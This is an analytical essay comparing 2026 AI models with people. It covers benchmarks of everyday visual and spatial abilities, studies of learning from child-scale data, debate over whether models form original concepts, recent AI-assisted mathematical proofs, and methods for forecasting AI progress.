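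These benchmarks are also tidier than most jobs, because the models get their instructions once and hand in their work once. They don't have to learn a company's habits over several months or remember what a client disliked last time. A model that could do neither might still get a perfect score, so Brand and Burnham expect people to delegate more tasks to high-scoring models, but don't expect AI to take over whole jobs.

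Comparing models with people removes much of the uncertainty. If we add one person to the five imaginary models, scoring 60 on A, 55 on B and 95 on C, the variance on C rises from zero to about 1,200. C alone now makes up the largest factor, which accounts for 78% of the variance in the raw scores. The models' scores have not changed, and C varies only because the sample now includes someone without the gap.

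GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI work with a professional's, so they are suited to testing whether an AI can replace the professional. But a model could lose that comparison because it can't do something every adult can, or because it isn't very good at a specialist skill such as video editing. Giving the same tasks to people with no special training would help show which.

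## How AI does on tasks that nearly everyone can do

In 2026 several research groups built tests from the kind of easy questions that intelligence tests leave out, and gave them to leading AI models. The models did far worse than people on some, but on two others, which tested spatial reasoning, the best models did as well as people or better.

### Right once and right every time

Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* on 24 November 2026. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected popular social media posts about silly mistakes by AI models, sorted the mistakes into narrow skills, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, needed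 no expertise, and would make a leading model look absurd for failing it. At least one of five models from the spring of 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.

Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four. The questions in a family differ in wording, objects or layout but share the same logic, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 79 families that use pictures and 57 that use only text.

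The five best of the 18 models got 96–98% of the questions right on a single try. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, so the best models made fewer mistakes than the raters. The questions were "easy" only in a loose sense, since the raters missed some of them and the researchers kept an original question if at least three of four raters got it right.

Kelly and colleagues' main measure, which they call family pass^4, is much stricter. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. If p₁ to p₄ are its chances of getting each question right on one try, then

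chance of passing the family = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)⁴

and the model's score is the average over all the families. The top five averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

The fall from about 97% to 86% is smaller than chance alone would have produced. A model with a 97% chance of getting each question right would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). Astra got 97.8% on single tries, which would give 70% for 16 in a row if its mistakes were random, but it scored 92.4%. Its mistakes must therefore cluster in a few families.

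Astra's mistakes make up 2.2% of all its answers and must be spread across at least 7.6% of the families, or about ten. Even if they all fell in those ten, Astra would still get about 71% of the answers there right. The top five models also solved every family at least once in four attempts. We would expect this from models that have the necessary skills but don't always use them successfully.

Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. The exam tests what infants learn much less thoroughly, because only four families cover common sense and basic physics, including gravity and whether hidden objects continue to exist.

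### A missing ability and an unreliable one

A model that scores 50% on single tries might have an even chance on every question. Or it might always get half of them right and always get the other half wrong. Repeated attempts can tell these apart:

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every question | 50% | 94% | 6% |
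| Half always right, half always wrong | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model with an even chance of answering each question correctly can do every task, but too unreliably for anyone to depend on it. A model that always fails the same half of the questions may lack an ability that those questions need. Researchers can tell the two apart by asking each question repeatedly, whereas each baby in the puppet-show experiments chose only once.

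An occasional success is good evidence of an ability only when a guess would rarely be right. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would produce exactly the top row of the table. Nobody is likely to guess five colours in the right order, but a model that picked a number from three to six at random would give the correct number of steamless mugs, four, at least once in four attempts 68% of the time.

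Unreliability can also do as much damage as inability. An AI agent that takes 30 steps, each with an independent 97% chance of success, would finish without a mistake only 40% of the time. If its mistakes clustered in a few kinds of step, as they do on Humanity's First Exam, it would do better, and someone could learn which steps to check.

### What a picture implies

People have a much larger lead on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a test that Scale AI and another AI company, Elorian, released in October 2026. It has 522 tasks, 288 with an image and 234 with a video clip. Test-takers have to work out something the scene implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone stopped running after a bus. Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and reviewers rejected 85% of them over three rounds, often because the task needed only sharp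 eyesight or the answer was debatable.

Twenty people who answered the questions in their own words got 93.1% right. They were unsure about 63 of the tasks, but got 85.7% of those right. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 44.6%. Most of the 25 models scored below 40%, and 21 of the 25 did worst on social questions.

The models did poorly without the images and videos. Astra's score fell to 6.6% when the researchers removed them. The marking doesn't seem to explain the gap either. An AI model marked the answers, but when the researchers had models from two other companies re-mark a sample, the verdicts agreed more than 95% of the time.

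Guo and colleagues classified 8,573 failed answers by cause. In 53% the model misread something visible, in 41% it failed to infer something hidden, and in only 5% it saw and inferred correctly but reasoned badly. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them made the same kind of mistake.

AI models also repeat some mistakes across attempts. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of a striped flag blowing towards the camera. Three leading models, including Astra, answered on all three attempts that the wind was blowing from right to left. All six examples on the page follow this pattern, but Elorian chose them, so they don't show how common it is.

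But many of the failures went away when the models could look more closely at the images. Guo and colleagues tested four models on 388 of the tasks, using software that let the models work in many steps and use tools, for example to crop or enlarge an image. Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%. Their first scores evidently understated how much of the needed skill they had. Astra still had the best result, at 59.3%.

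Models sometimes assume that two things that overlap in a flat picture are lined up in space, and the tools reduced these mistakes only from 102 to 101. This looks more like a missing ability than the other mistakes do, although the models look better on other questions about depth.

### Counting, tracing and matching

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at ByteDance and several Chinese universities, tests simpler kinds of seeing. Its 2,876 questions include working out how many eggs three trays can hold and following a line through a crossing. Three annotators had to answer each question correctly on their own. The researchers also removed questions that someone could answer from the text alone, and finally those that were too easy for existing AI models.

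GPT-6 Astra had the best score in November, 65.6%, just ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max at 63.9%. The scoring was generous because a model got credit if any of its three attempts was right. Astra failed about a third of the questions on all three attempts, which is harder to attribute to unreliability than the results of Humanity's First Exam. No model scored above 27.5% on counting.

Some of these questions require skills that not everyone has. Questions about reading text and interpreting things such as charts make up 71% of the test, and some of the reading questions are in less common languages. Astra scored 82.5% on the category that includes charts, far better than on counting, even though children learn to count years before they learn to read charts.

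*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 388 questions based on ideas from textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while adults scored 94.1%. In a pilot study, Gemini also scored about 20 points below six-year-olds.

Some scores were much lower than the averages. At following tangled lines from one end to the other, adults got 89.5% right, GPT-5.2 got 31.6%, and Gemini got only 13.2%, although Gemini was well ahead of GPT-5.2 overall. Gemini also got 14.7% on finding matching pictures, where adults got 80%. So even vision was not a single skill that a model either had or lacked. These scores describe AI at the start of 2026, and all these models have since had several successors.

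### Spatial tasks on which models match or beat people

In November 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford published *FlowBench*, which tests the ability to imagine a change. The taker sees a picture, reads that someone moves an object a certain distance, and answers a multiple-choice question about the result, such as whether the object would now be closer to the camera than another one. One set of questions comes from videos of robots moving things on tables, and another comes from computer-generated homes.

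| Scenes | Guessing | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tabletops | 37.6% | 77.2% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Simulated homes | 35.8% | 64.2% | 60.2% | 56.6% (lowest reasoning effort) |

The human scores come from only 403 answers on the real scenes and 120 on the simulated ones. If we treat the answers as independent, the margins of error are about 4 and 9 points, respectively. People's small lead over Astra in the simulated homes could be due to chance, but the models' lead of about 12 points on the real scenes probably isn't.

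The models also seem to imagine the move fairly well. When Liu and colleagues showed them a picture of the result instead of having them imagine it, Astra's score rose by only 3.1 points and Fable's by 5.0. Asked which object would be closer to the camera, Astra was right 83.3% of the time and people were right 70.4% of the time. So the depth errors on Humanity's Sixth Sense can't mean that leading models are unable to judge depth in general.

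A smaller model that anyone can download, Qwen3-VL-8B, could also learn the skill. Training on FlowBench's simulated examples raised its score in the simulated homes from 46.9% to 76.3%, well above people's score. At least for this skill, the low initial score poorly predicted what the same kind of model could learn.

One weakness of FlowBench as a test of universal abilities is that people aren't very good at it. People push a cup aside to make room for a plate every day without measuring anything, but FlowBench's questions about real scenes give distances in centimetres, with the width of a nearby object for scale. That may favour test-takers who calculate over those who picture the move.

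The same problem affects Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, in which an AI agent looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment and draws its floor plan. Half of the score depends on how well the agent works out which rooms connect:

overlap = connections in both plans ÷ connections in either plan

The rest depends on things like the number of rooms and doors. On a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect ones score 1, Gemini 4 Carbon and people both score 0.586. The models drew plans for 50 apartments but people for only 12, so the exact tie means little. Both scores are also far from perfect. Nearly everyone can learn their way around a home by walking through it, but reconstructing its layout from photographs is a different and harder task.

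### What a failure can show

Choosing test questions because models fail them can make failure look much more common than it is. Suppose a model always gets 95% of everyday questions right and gets the other 5% wrong two times in five. Its overall failure rate is 2%. A researcher then gives it four attempts at each question and keeps only those it fails at least once. The remaining questions all come from the difficult 5%, so the model fails 40% of the time on the finished test, twenty times as often as in everyday use. If the model instead had a 2% chance of failing each question, its failure rate on the finished test would still be 2%.

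This objection applies to Humanity's First Exam, though the screening used older models and many of its questions needed only one failure to qualify. The objection matters more for HumanSightBench. The 27.5% score on counting covers only the questions left after Su and colleagues removed the ones models found too easy, so it doesn't mean that models fail at counting nearly three-quarters of the time. Models probably are weak at counting, because counting objects in pictures was also their hardest kind of maths item in LEVANTE-bench, which uses ordinary children's tests.

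The way questions are selected can also make people look more capable than they are. If one adult in ten would fail a question, all three of HumanSightBench's annotators will still get it right 73% of the time, so it will probably stay in the test.

A model may also see the answer but be unable to put it into words. People often solve a maze by drawing a line through it, and would find the same route tedious to describe. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted 280 of the BabyVision questions so that a model could answer by drawing on the picture. Image and video generators showed promising gains at following paths and spotting small differences, although their answers were still unreliable. But the generators are different systems from the models that answered in words, so their success doesn't prove that those models have the skill. Still, the explanation is plausible, because Piaget's hiding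 task seems to have underestimated babies in a similar way, by requiring them to reach for the toy.

The way a test is set up can also hide an ability. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it. In video tasks, a model can't see what happens between the frames it receives. On those in Humanity's Sixth Sense, Astra gained 17.9 points when it received up to 500 frames of each clip instead of 10.

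Humanity's Sixth Sense holds up best against these objections. Guo and colleagues describe no step that removes questions because models answer them correctly, and the best model was still more than 30 points behind people even with tools and many steps. The annotators may have shared a culture, which matters for questions about what someone feels or who is in charge, and Guo and colleagues warn against treating those answers as universal. But on physical and spatial questions, where culture should matter much less, Astra scored 53.6% and people 94.9%. The models of October 2026 clearly lacked much of what most adults take in at a glance, though their mistakes were varied enough that a single missing ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

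BabyVision also holds up against the objection about selection, since Chen and colleagues filtered its questions for clarity and cultural knowledge and do not mention using model failures to choose them. Its main limitation now is its age.

### How fast the gaps are closing

Guo and colleagues tested several versions of the same models, which gives some idea of the pace on Humanity's Sixth Sense:

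| Model line | Earlier version | Next version | Latest version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 23.5% (4.8) | 30.5% (5) | 44.6% (5.5) |
| GPT Sol | 30.0% (5.6) | 31.2% (6) | 46.6% (6.1) |
| Gemini Flash | 31.9% (3.6) | 39.8% (3.7) | 41.6% (3.8) |

Kelly and colleagues were still using Claude Opus 4.7 to screen questions in May and June 2026, so the 21-point gain across the three Opus scores probably took less than half a year, which is very fast. If Astra's successors each added 15 points, the third would pass the human score. But GPT Sol gained only about one point between versions 5.6 and 6, so a forecast based on a few versions could easily be wrong. The October results leave out GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may already have narrowed the gap.

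Progress on Blueprint-Bench 2 has been fast as well. GPT-5.5, one of the three leaders when the benchmark came out in May, scored 0.362, and Andon Labs estimates that the best score has been rising by about 0.04 a month. That was enough for Gemini 4 Carbon to catch up with people within the year. New models sometimes score lower than their predecessors, though. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.145, down from Opus 4.7's 0.245.

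More thinking time seems to help least where the models are weakest. On Humanity's First Exam, extra reasoning improved answers to text and symbol questions far more than answers to visual ones. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, it sometimes lowered scores. Astra's score on working out what had happened before a scene fell by 14 points with one more level of reasoning effort. The recent gains therefore probably come more from better models than from letting the same models think for longer.

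Humanity's First Exam may become a poor measure of how fast the gap is closing. Rojas reports that Google is running a public contest until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and expects the winning entries to shape later versions. If the organisers keep replacing questions that models have mastered with ones they fail, scores could stay about the same for years even as such failures become rarer in ordinary use.

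## Whether AI forms concepts and learns from experience as children do

Having a skill is different from being able to acquire one. A model that counts mugs perfectly would get the same score whether it learned from a few examples, as a child does, or from millions of captioned pictures. Benson-Tilsen's argument about world construction mostly concerns acquiring skills.

### Ideas a learner forms and ideas it copies

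In the 2025 dialogue with Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen distinguishes getting an idea "originarily", by coming to understand it oneself, from getting it non-originarily, by taking it from elsewhere, for example by copying. An originary idea doesn't have to be new to the world. A child who works out that some things are for sitting on has formed the concept of a chair originarily, even though billions of people had it before.

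Demski agreed that the language models of 2025 had mostly copied the concept of a chair from people, but thought the models had a little ability to form ideas, which would grow as they got larger. Demski's evidence was an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained models on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function f, for example that f turns 2 into 7 and 5 into 16. Afterwards, the models could sometimes write the code for f, which here multiplies by three and adds one. Benson-Tilsen replied that such a model only attaches a name to ideas it already has, which is like learning the word "chair" rather than forming the concept.

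That is a fair reply to this experiment, but it is hard to apply generally because most new concepts combine older ones. Benson-Tilsen ran into the same difficulty with a thought experiment about removing everything related to angular momentum from a model's training data to see whether the model would come up with the idea. Benson-Tilsen later commented that the example was confused. Textbooks now define angular momentum using the cross product, an operation on vectors, but physicists studied angular momentum in detail well before anyone developed the cross product, so it isn't clear whether to remove the cross product too.

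### When a model learns

A model could learn at three different times:

- During training, the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts text well or solves practice problems.
- During a conversation, the model can pick up a rule from what it reads and apply it at once. Its parameters stay the same, so it loses the rule when the text is gone.
- After release, a model that kept learning would do better next month because of what it did this month.

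Children form concepts, learn from experience and remember what they learned as part of one process. A toddler who discovers on Monday that a saucepan makes a good drum still knows it on Friday. Most released models have fixed parameters, so they rely on notes or saved conversations to retain anything new. A model can also be bad at one kind of learning and good at another, since it may need trillions of words to learn English but only a few moves to learn a game.

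### A child's words and a model's words

*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) reports that children hear 10 million to 100 million words during early development, while developers often train language models on 1 trillion to 10 trillion. The models therefore get 10,000 to a million times as many. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (Vázquez Martínez and Yang, 2026) estimates that a group of English-speaking two- and three-year-olds had heard 10–20 million words, of which only 5–10 million were much use for learning grammar, because babies spend most of their first year learning the sounds of their language.

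This ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability. The model learns chemistry, contract law and dozens of languages, which no three-year-old knows. The child also sees, touches and moves things, and may have started with some core knowledge from evolution. A fairer comparison of sample efficiency (how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill) would give a model as much data as a child gets and test it on things a child can do.

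### What models learn from a child's share of words

BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, limits how much text entrants can use to train language models. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues describe the rules in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). One track allows under 100 million words and another under 10 million, and the 2026 competition also has a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the organisers want methods that need less data, and models similar enough to people that experiments on the models might reveal something about how people learn.

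BabyLM changed Demski's mind about how much data models need. Models trained on a human amount of language, 100 million words, had roughly matched GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, with some changes to their design and more passes over the same text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of web pages, or roughly seven billion words, so matching it with 100 million would take about one-seventieth as much text. Demski expected AI companies to adopt similar methods when they ran short of data, and pointed out that larger models already learn more from each word.

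Benson-Tilsen answered that GPT-2's level is much worse than that of modern models. I don't think this refutes Demski's point that the need for data isn't fixed, but a reduction in the data needed to reach GPT-2's level may not carry over to GPT-6's.

Vázquez Martínez and Yang compared 45 language models, including BabyLM winners, with 12 two- and three-year-olds on their use of "the" and "a". They first asked whether a speaker combines the two words freely with nouns or has only memorised phrases such as "the bathroom":

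overlap = nouns used with both words ÷ nouns used with either word

The children's overlap was 0.251, close to the 0.242 that free combination would produce. The researchers then looked at how often speakers switched between "the" and "a" when repeating a noun the other person had just used. If someone asks about "the dog", a reply about "a dog" usually means a different animal. Choosing by coin toss would produce a switch 50% of the time, but the children switched 23% of the time and adults talking to each other 22%.

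Thirty of the 45 models passed the overlap test, including some trained on only 10 million words, though the researchers discount four models that always chose the same word. But no model trained on a child's amount of data passed both tests. Two of the 10-million-word models switched 43–44% of the time, so which dog the conversation was about seemed to have little effect on their choices.

Only two models passed both tests. One had trained on 30 billion words, but the other had trained on 100 million, or five to ten times what these children had heard. For this skill, the gap in data is therefore far smaller than the usual ratio suggests, which supports Demski. GPT-2 narrowly failed both tests. It switched 25% of the time, and a model passed if its results didn't differ significantly from the human benchmark, so slightly noisier answers might have passed. Many of the models had probably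 also seen these children's conversations in training, which makes the failures stronger evidence than the passes.

### Models trained on what children hear and see

Much of the text in BabyLM's mixture isn't speech to children. Feng and colleagues transcribed the speech of 20 English-speaking families from recordings made at home by cameras that young children wore on their heads. They trained a separate model on each family's transcripts and another on all the transcripts together.

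| Training text | Grammar | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| One family (average, 0.14 million word pieces) | 55% | 50% |
| All 20 families (2.8 million word pieces) | 67% | 50% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

These results are for the small version of GPT-2's design, and the other three designs gave similar results. The models learned some grammar but nothing measurable about which everyday events are plausible. Feng and colleagues suggest that conversation at home covers too little of the wider world. Parents also have no reason to tell a child that a dropped cup falls, because the child can see it. The models had only the words. Even the combined transcripts contain less speech than a child hears in a year, so these results don't yet show what a model could learn from a whole childhood of speech.

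*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 863 hours of video from children's head cameras, then tested them on matching words and sentences to one of two pictures. Two model designs scored 50.5% and 53.6%, barely above guessing. The same designs scored 62% and 67% after training on a similar amount of captioned photographs.

The models seem to do worse on baby video because people rarely describe what a baby is looking at. Lin and colleagues measured how much better words fit the image they came with than a random image, on a scale from 0 to 1. Captioned photographs scored 0.92 and the baby video 0.01. To check that this mismatch was the cause, they shuffled the photographs' captions. The models fell to chance when every caption was on the wrong photograph, but the better design still got 61% when three-quarters of the captions were shuffled, well above its result on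 baby video.

Children learn words from this sort of experience. Lin and colleagues suggest that models would need to follow gaze and pointing, connect speech with things seen shortly before or after it, and link words to actions and their effects. A model trained on recorded video also can't point at something and wait for its name. The 863 hours come from many children and add up to only about ten weeks of one child's waking life.

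This failure is about attaching words to things, which Benson-Tilsen considers the less important part of learning about chairs. The vision network did better by itself. After training on frames from the baby video without any words, it scored about 51% on a set of object and digit recognition tests, where guessing would score 2%. DINOv2, a widely used vision network with far more training, scored 76%. The researchers supplied category labels for testing, but the network had already learned to represent many differences between kinds of things without copying anyone's names for them. That is at least a small step towards forming a concept originarily, though it falls well short of knowing what a chair is for.

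### Learning a game without instructions

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he gives a formula that, without its weights, comes to this:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what a learner starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. On this definition, a system that becomes good at chess after a million games is less intelligent than one that becomes equally good after a hundred.

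The newest version of his ARC test, ARC-AGI-3, measures learning within a session. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of new games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move and click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player worked out in earlier ones. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, simple physics and characters with goals.

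The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with first-time human players, so a system that wins by trying everything scores badly. The human testers as a group could solve all the games, but one person might well get stuck on some of them.

The foundation reported in its paper that leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. By December, the gap had gone under one way of running the test. These scores are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and, for GPT-6 Astra, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

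| Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reported. GPT-6 Astra had already used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. It wrote out each game's rules as logical statements and made up its own shorthand to track what was happening. Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five of its Astra metrics after publication, so I treat the 96% as approximate.

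The two set-ups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, while the standard set-up is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms.

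This is good evidence that current models can work out unfamiliar rules and goals from a little experience. It is weaker evidence about Chollet's full definition, because the score counts moves in the game but leaves out the computation between moves and everything the model learned in training. Developers can also train models on similar material. The foundation noticed Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think using the standard colour codes from earlier ARC puzzles though the prompt didn't mention them, so it made the new hidden games differ more from the public ones. The games also don't require lasting learning, since a player can forget each one when it ends.

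Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones. Such tasks are closer to what Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

### New mathematical concepts

When another commenter pressed for results that would count against this view of AI, Benson-Tilsen listed three: an AI devising on its own many mathematical concepts about as interesting as those people devise, an AI doing insightful science on its own, or an AI matching the language models of the time with 1/300 of the training data.

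In the 2025 dialogue, Demski and Benson-Tilsen both assumed that models were poor at novel work. Demski said that when models tried to prove new theorems, their proofs usually contained a basic logical error. That is no longer true of the leading models. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

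In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." So the proof shows what a strong mathematician and a model can do together, and it doesn't meet the condition that the AI work on its own.

People seem to have contributed less to a result on the invariant subspace problem that Anthropic posted on 2 December. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed part of the space, other than zero alone, into itself. A five-page paper signed by Claude constructs an operator that doesn't. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers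 confirmed it, and proof-checking software accepted a formal version.

Both problems existed before the AI started, and a person had already stated exactly what would count as an answer. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize organisers made a similar distinction, saying that leading AI could now work exhaustively through open problems once people had formalised them. They also cited OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Their foundation had argued in the ARC-AGI-3 paper that reasoning models do best where they have good knowledge of the field and can check their answers exactly, and mathematics in Lean meets both conditions.

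Still, a proof that mathematicians failed to find for over 160 years probably contains some new ideas. Benson-Tilsen asked for many concepts that mathematicians find interesting, such as a new kind of mathematical object that others go on to use. We can check a proof in a day, but it may take years to see whether an idea in it becomes one of those concepts. I think that the condition isn't clearly met yet, but that the evidence from 2025 that models couldn't do original mathematics mostly no longer holds.

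Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, make a related distinction in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and others, September 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Nobody could learn why the Riemann hypothesis is true by reading 17 million lines of Lean. (A later version has 76,000 lines.) But the medallists are concerned with what mathematics needs, while Benson-Tilsen is asking what the AI can do, and a model might understand its own proof very well without helping anyone else understand it.

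### Science without human guidance

A disputed discovery in biology shows how hard it is to tell whether an AI formed an idea or copied it. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported the dispute in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

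Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them.

If the Copenhagen team was first, the discovery wasn't new, but it could still be originary, since independent reinvention counts. Benson-Tilsen's condition depends on where the idea for the search came from, which is unclear from the public accounts. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system did. Finding an unusual pattern in a database is useful, but an insightful piece of science would normally include some explanation of it.

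### The same performance from 300 times less data

This condition is easy to confuse with a different kind of progress. Developers have become much better at getting a given level of performance from less computation, but that doesn't mean they need less data. A common rule of thumb for training a language model is

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × words processed

where reading the same word twice counts as two words. (Strictly, the formula counts word pieces.) Here are three imaginary models that we can suppose perform equally well:

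| Model | Parameters | Different words | Passes over them | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 1 | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Less computation | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 1 | 6 × 10²³ |
| Less data | 1 trillion | 33 billion | 30 | 6 × 10²⁴ |

The model in the middle row takes a tenth of the computation to train but needs just as much text. The model in the bottom row saves no computation, but only that model would meet Benson-Tilsen's condition. BabyLM also treats text and computation separately. Its standard tracks limit entrants to ten passes over their training text but set no limit on computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out.

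None of the BabyLM or child-data results come near meeting the condition. Those models use far less than a 300th of the usual data, but they perform far below the models of 2025. If a company did meet the condition, we might not find out straight away, because the leading developers generally don't publish how much text they use.

Benson-Tilsen also ruled out a shortcut in advance. A developer could train a small model on the internal activity of a large one and then claim that the small model had needed very little data, although the large one had already been trained on trillions of words. Feng and colleagues did a mild version of this when they also trained models on up to 200 million word pieces of simple dialogue written by GPT-4. Those models improved steadily on all the tests, including world knowledge. They may have improved simply because the dialogues were more varied than real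 family conversation, but the dialogues also carried some of what GPT-4 had learned from far more text.

Even a model that met the condition would need much more data than a child does. Dividing 1–10 trillion words by 300 gives 3–33 billion, which is still about 30 to 3,300 times as many as a child hears.

Benson-Tilsen argues that poor sample efficiency is a sign that models lack the algorithms that let people both learn from little data and come up with new ideas, not that needing too much data would itself make AI fail at research. That inference was reasonable when models did neither. The proofs of 2026 weaken it because they are direct evidence about whether models can come up with new ideas. A model that can do so while still needing trillions of words to learn from would show that one ability can exist without the other.

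## What the argument means for forecasts of AI progress

A forecaster who thinks AI models lack some common human ability still has to decide how far to push back the predicted date. The delay could be decades, or nothing if the work doesn't need the ability or a human colleague can supply it.

### Benchmarks and gaps

In April 2025 a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. One of the methods behind its dates was "benchmarks and gaps", which has three steps:

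1. Choose a benchmark that resembles the job, and extrapolate the scores to the date when AI will match the best people. The group used RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks.
2. List what the job requires that the benchmark leaves out, such as longer projects, larger bodies of code and working without quick feedback.
3. Estimate how long each gap will take to close, and add up the estimates. If AI is speeding up research by then, shorten them.

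As a formula, leaving out the uncertainty in each number, this is

arrival = date AI matches the benchmark + (listed gaps + allowance for unlisted gaps) ÷ speed-up

An ability that everyone has, and that forecasters leave off their list, enters the forecast only through the allowance for unlisted differences, if at all. Forecasters make the list by comparing the test with the job as people do it. They will notice that real projects last longer than the test and come with vaguer instructions. They are less likely to notice that the work also depends on remembering last week, because everyone on the project can do that.

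A forecast's median may not show its allowance for unlisted abilities. Suppose AI will match a benchmark in 12 months and closing the listed gaps will take another 15, for a total of 27. If there is also a 20% chance that the job needs an unlisted ability that will take ten more years, the median is still 27 months, but the mean rises to 51. Some published forecasts have a long tail of this kind. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI will be so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. In August 2026 Eli Lifland gave a 50% chance that this would happen by January 2030, but a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

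The formula also assumes that researchers close the gaps one after another. If they work on all of them at once, the date depends on the gap that takes longest to close, so overlooking that gap distorts the forecast far more than overlooking several shorter ones.

### Whether strengths can make up for a weakness

Suppose a job draws on two abilities, and an AI system scores 16 on one and 1 on the other. Its overall performance depends on how the two combine:

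| How the abilities combine | Scores of 16 and 1 | Strength doubled (32 and 1) | Weaker ability missing (16 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths compensate (average) | 8.5 | 16.5 | 8 |
| In between (geometric mean) | 4 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Each ability is necessary (minimum) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

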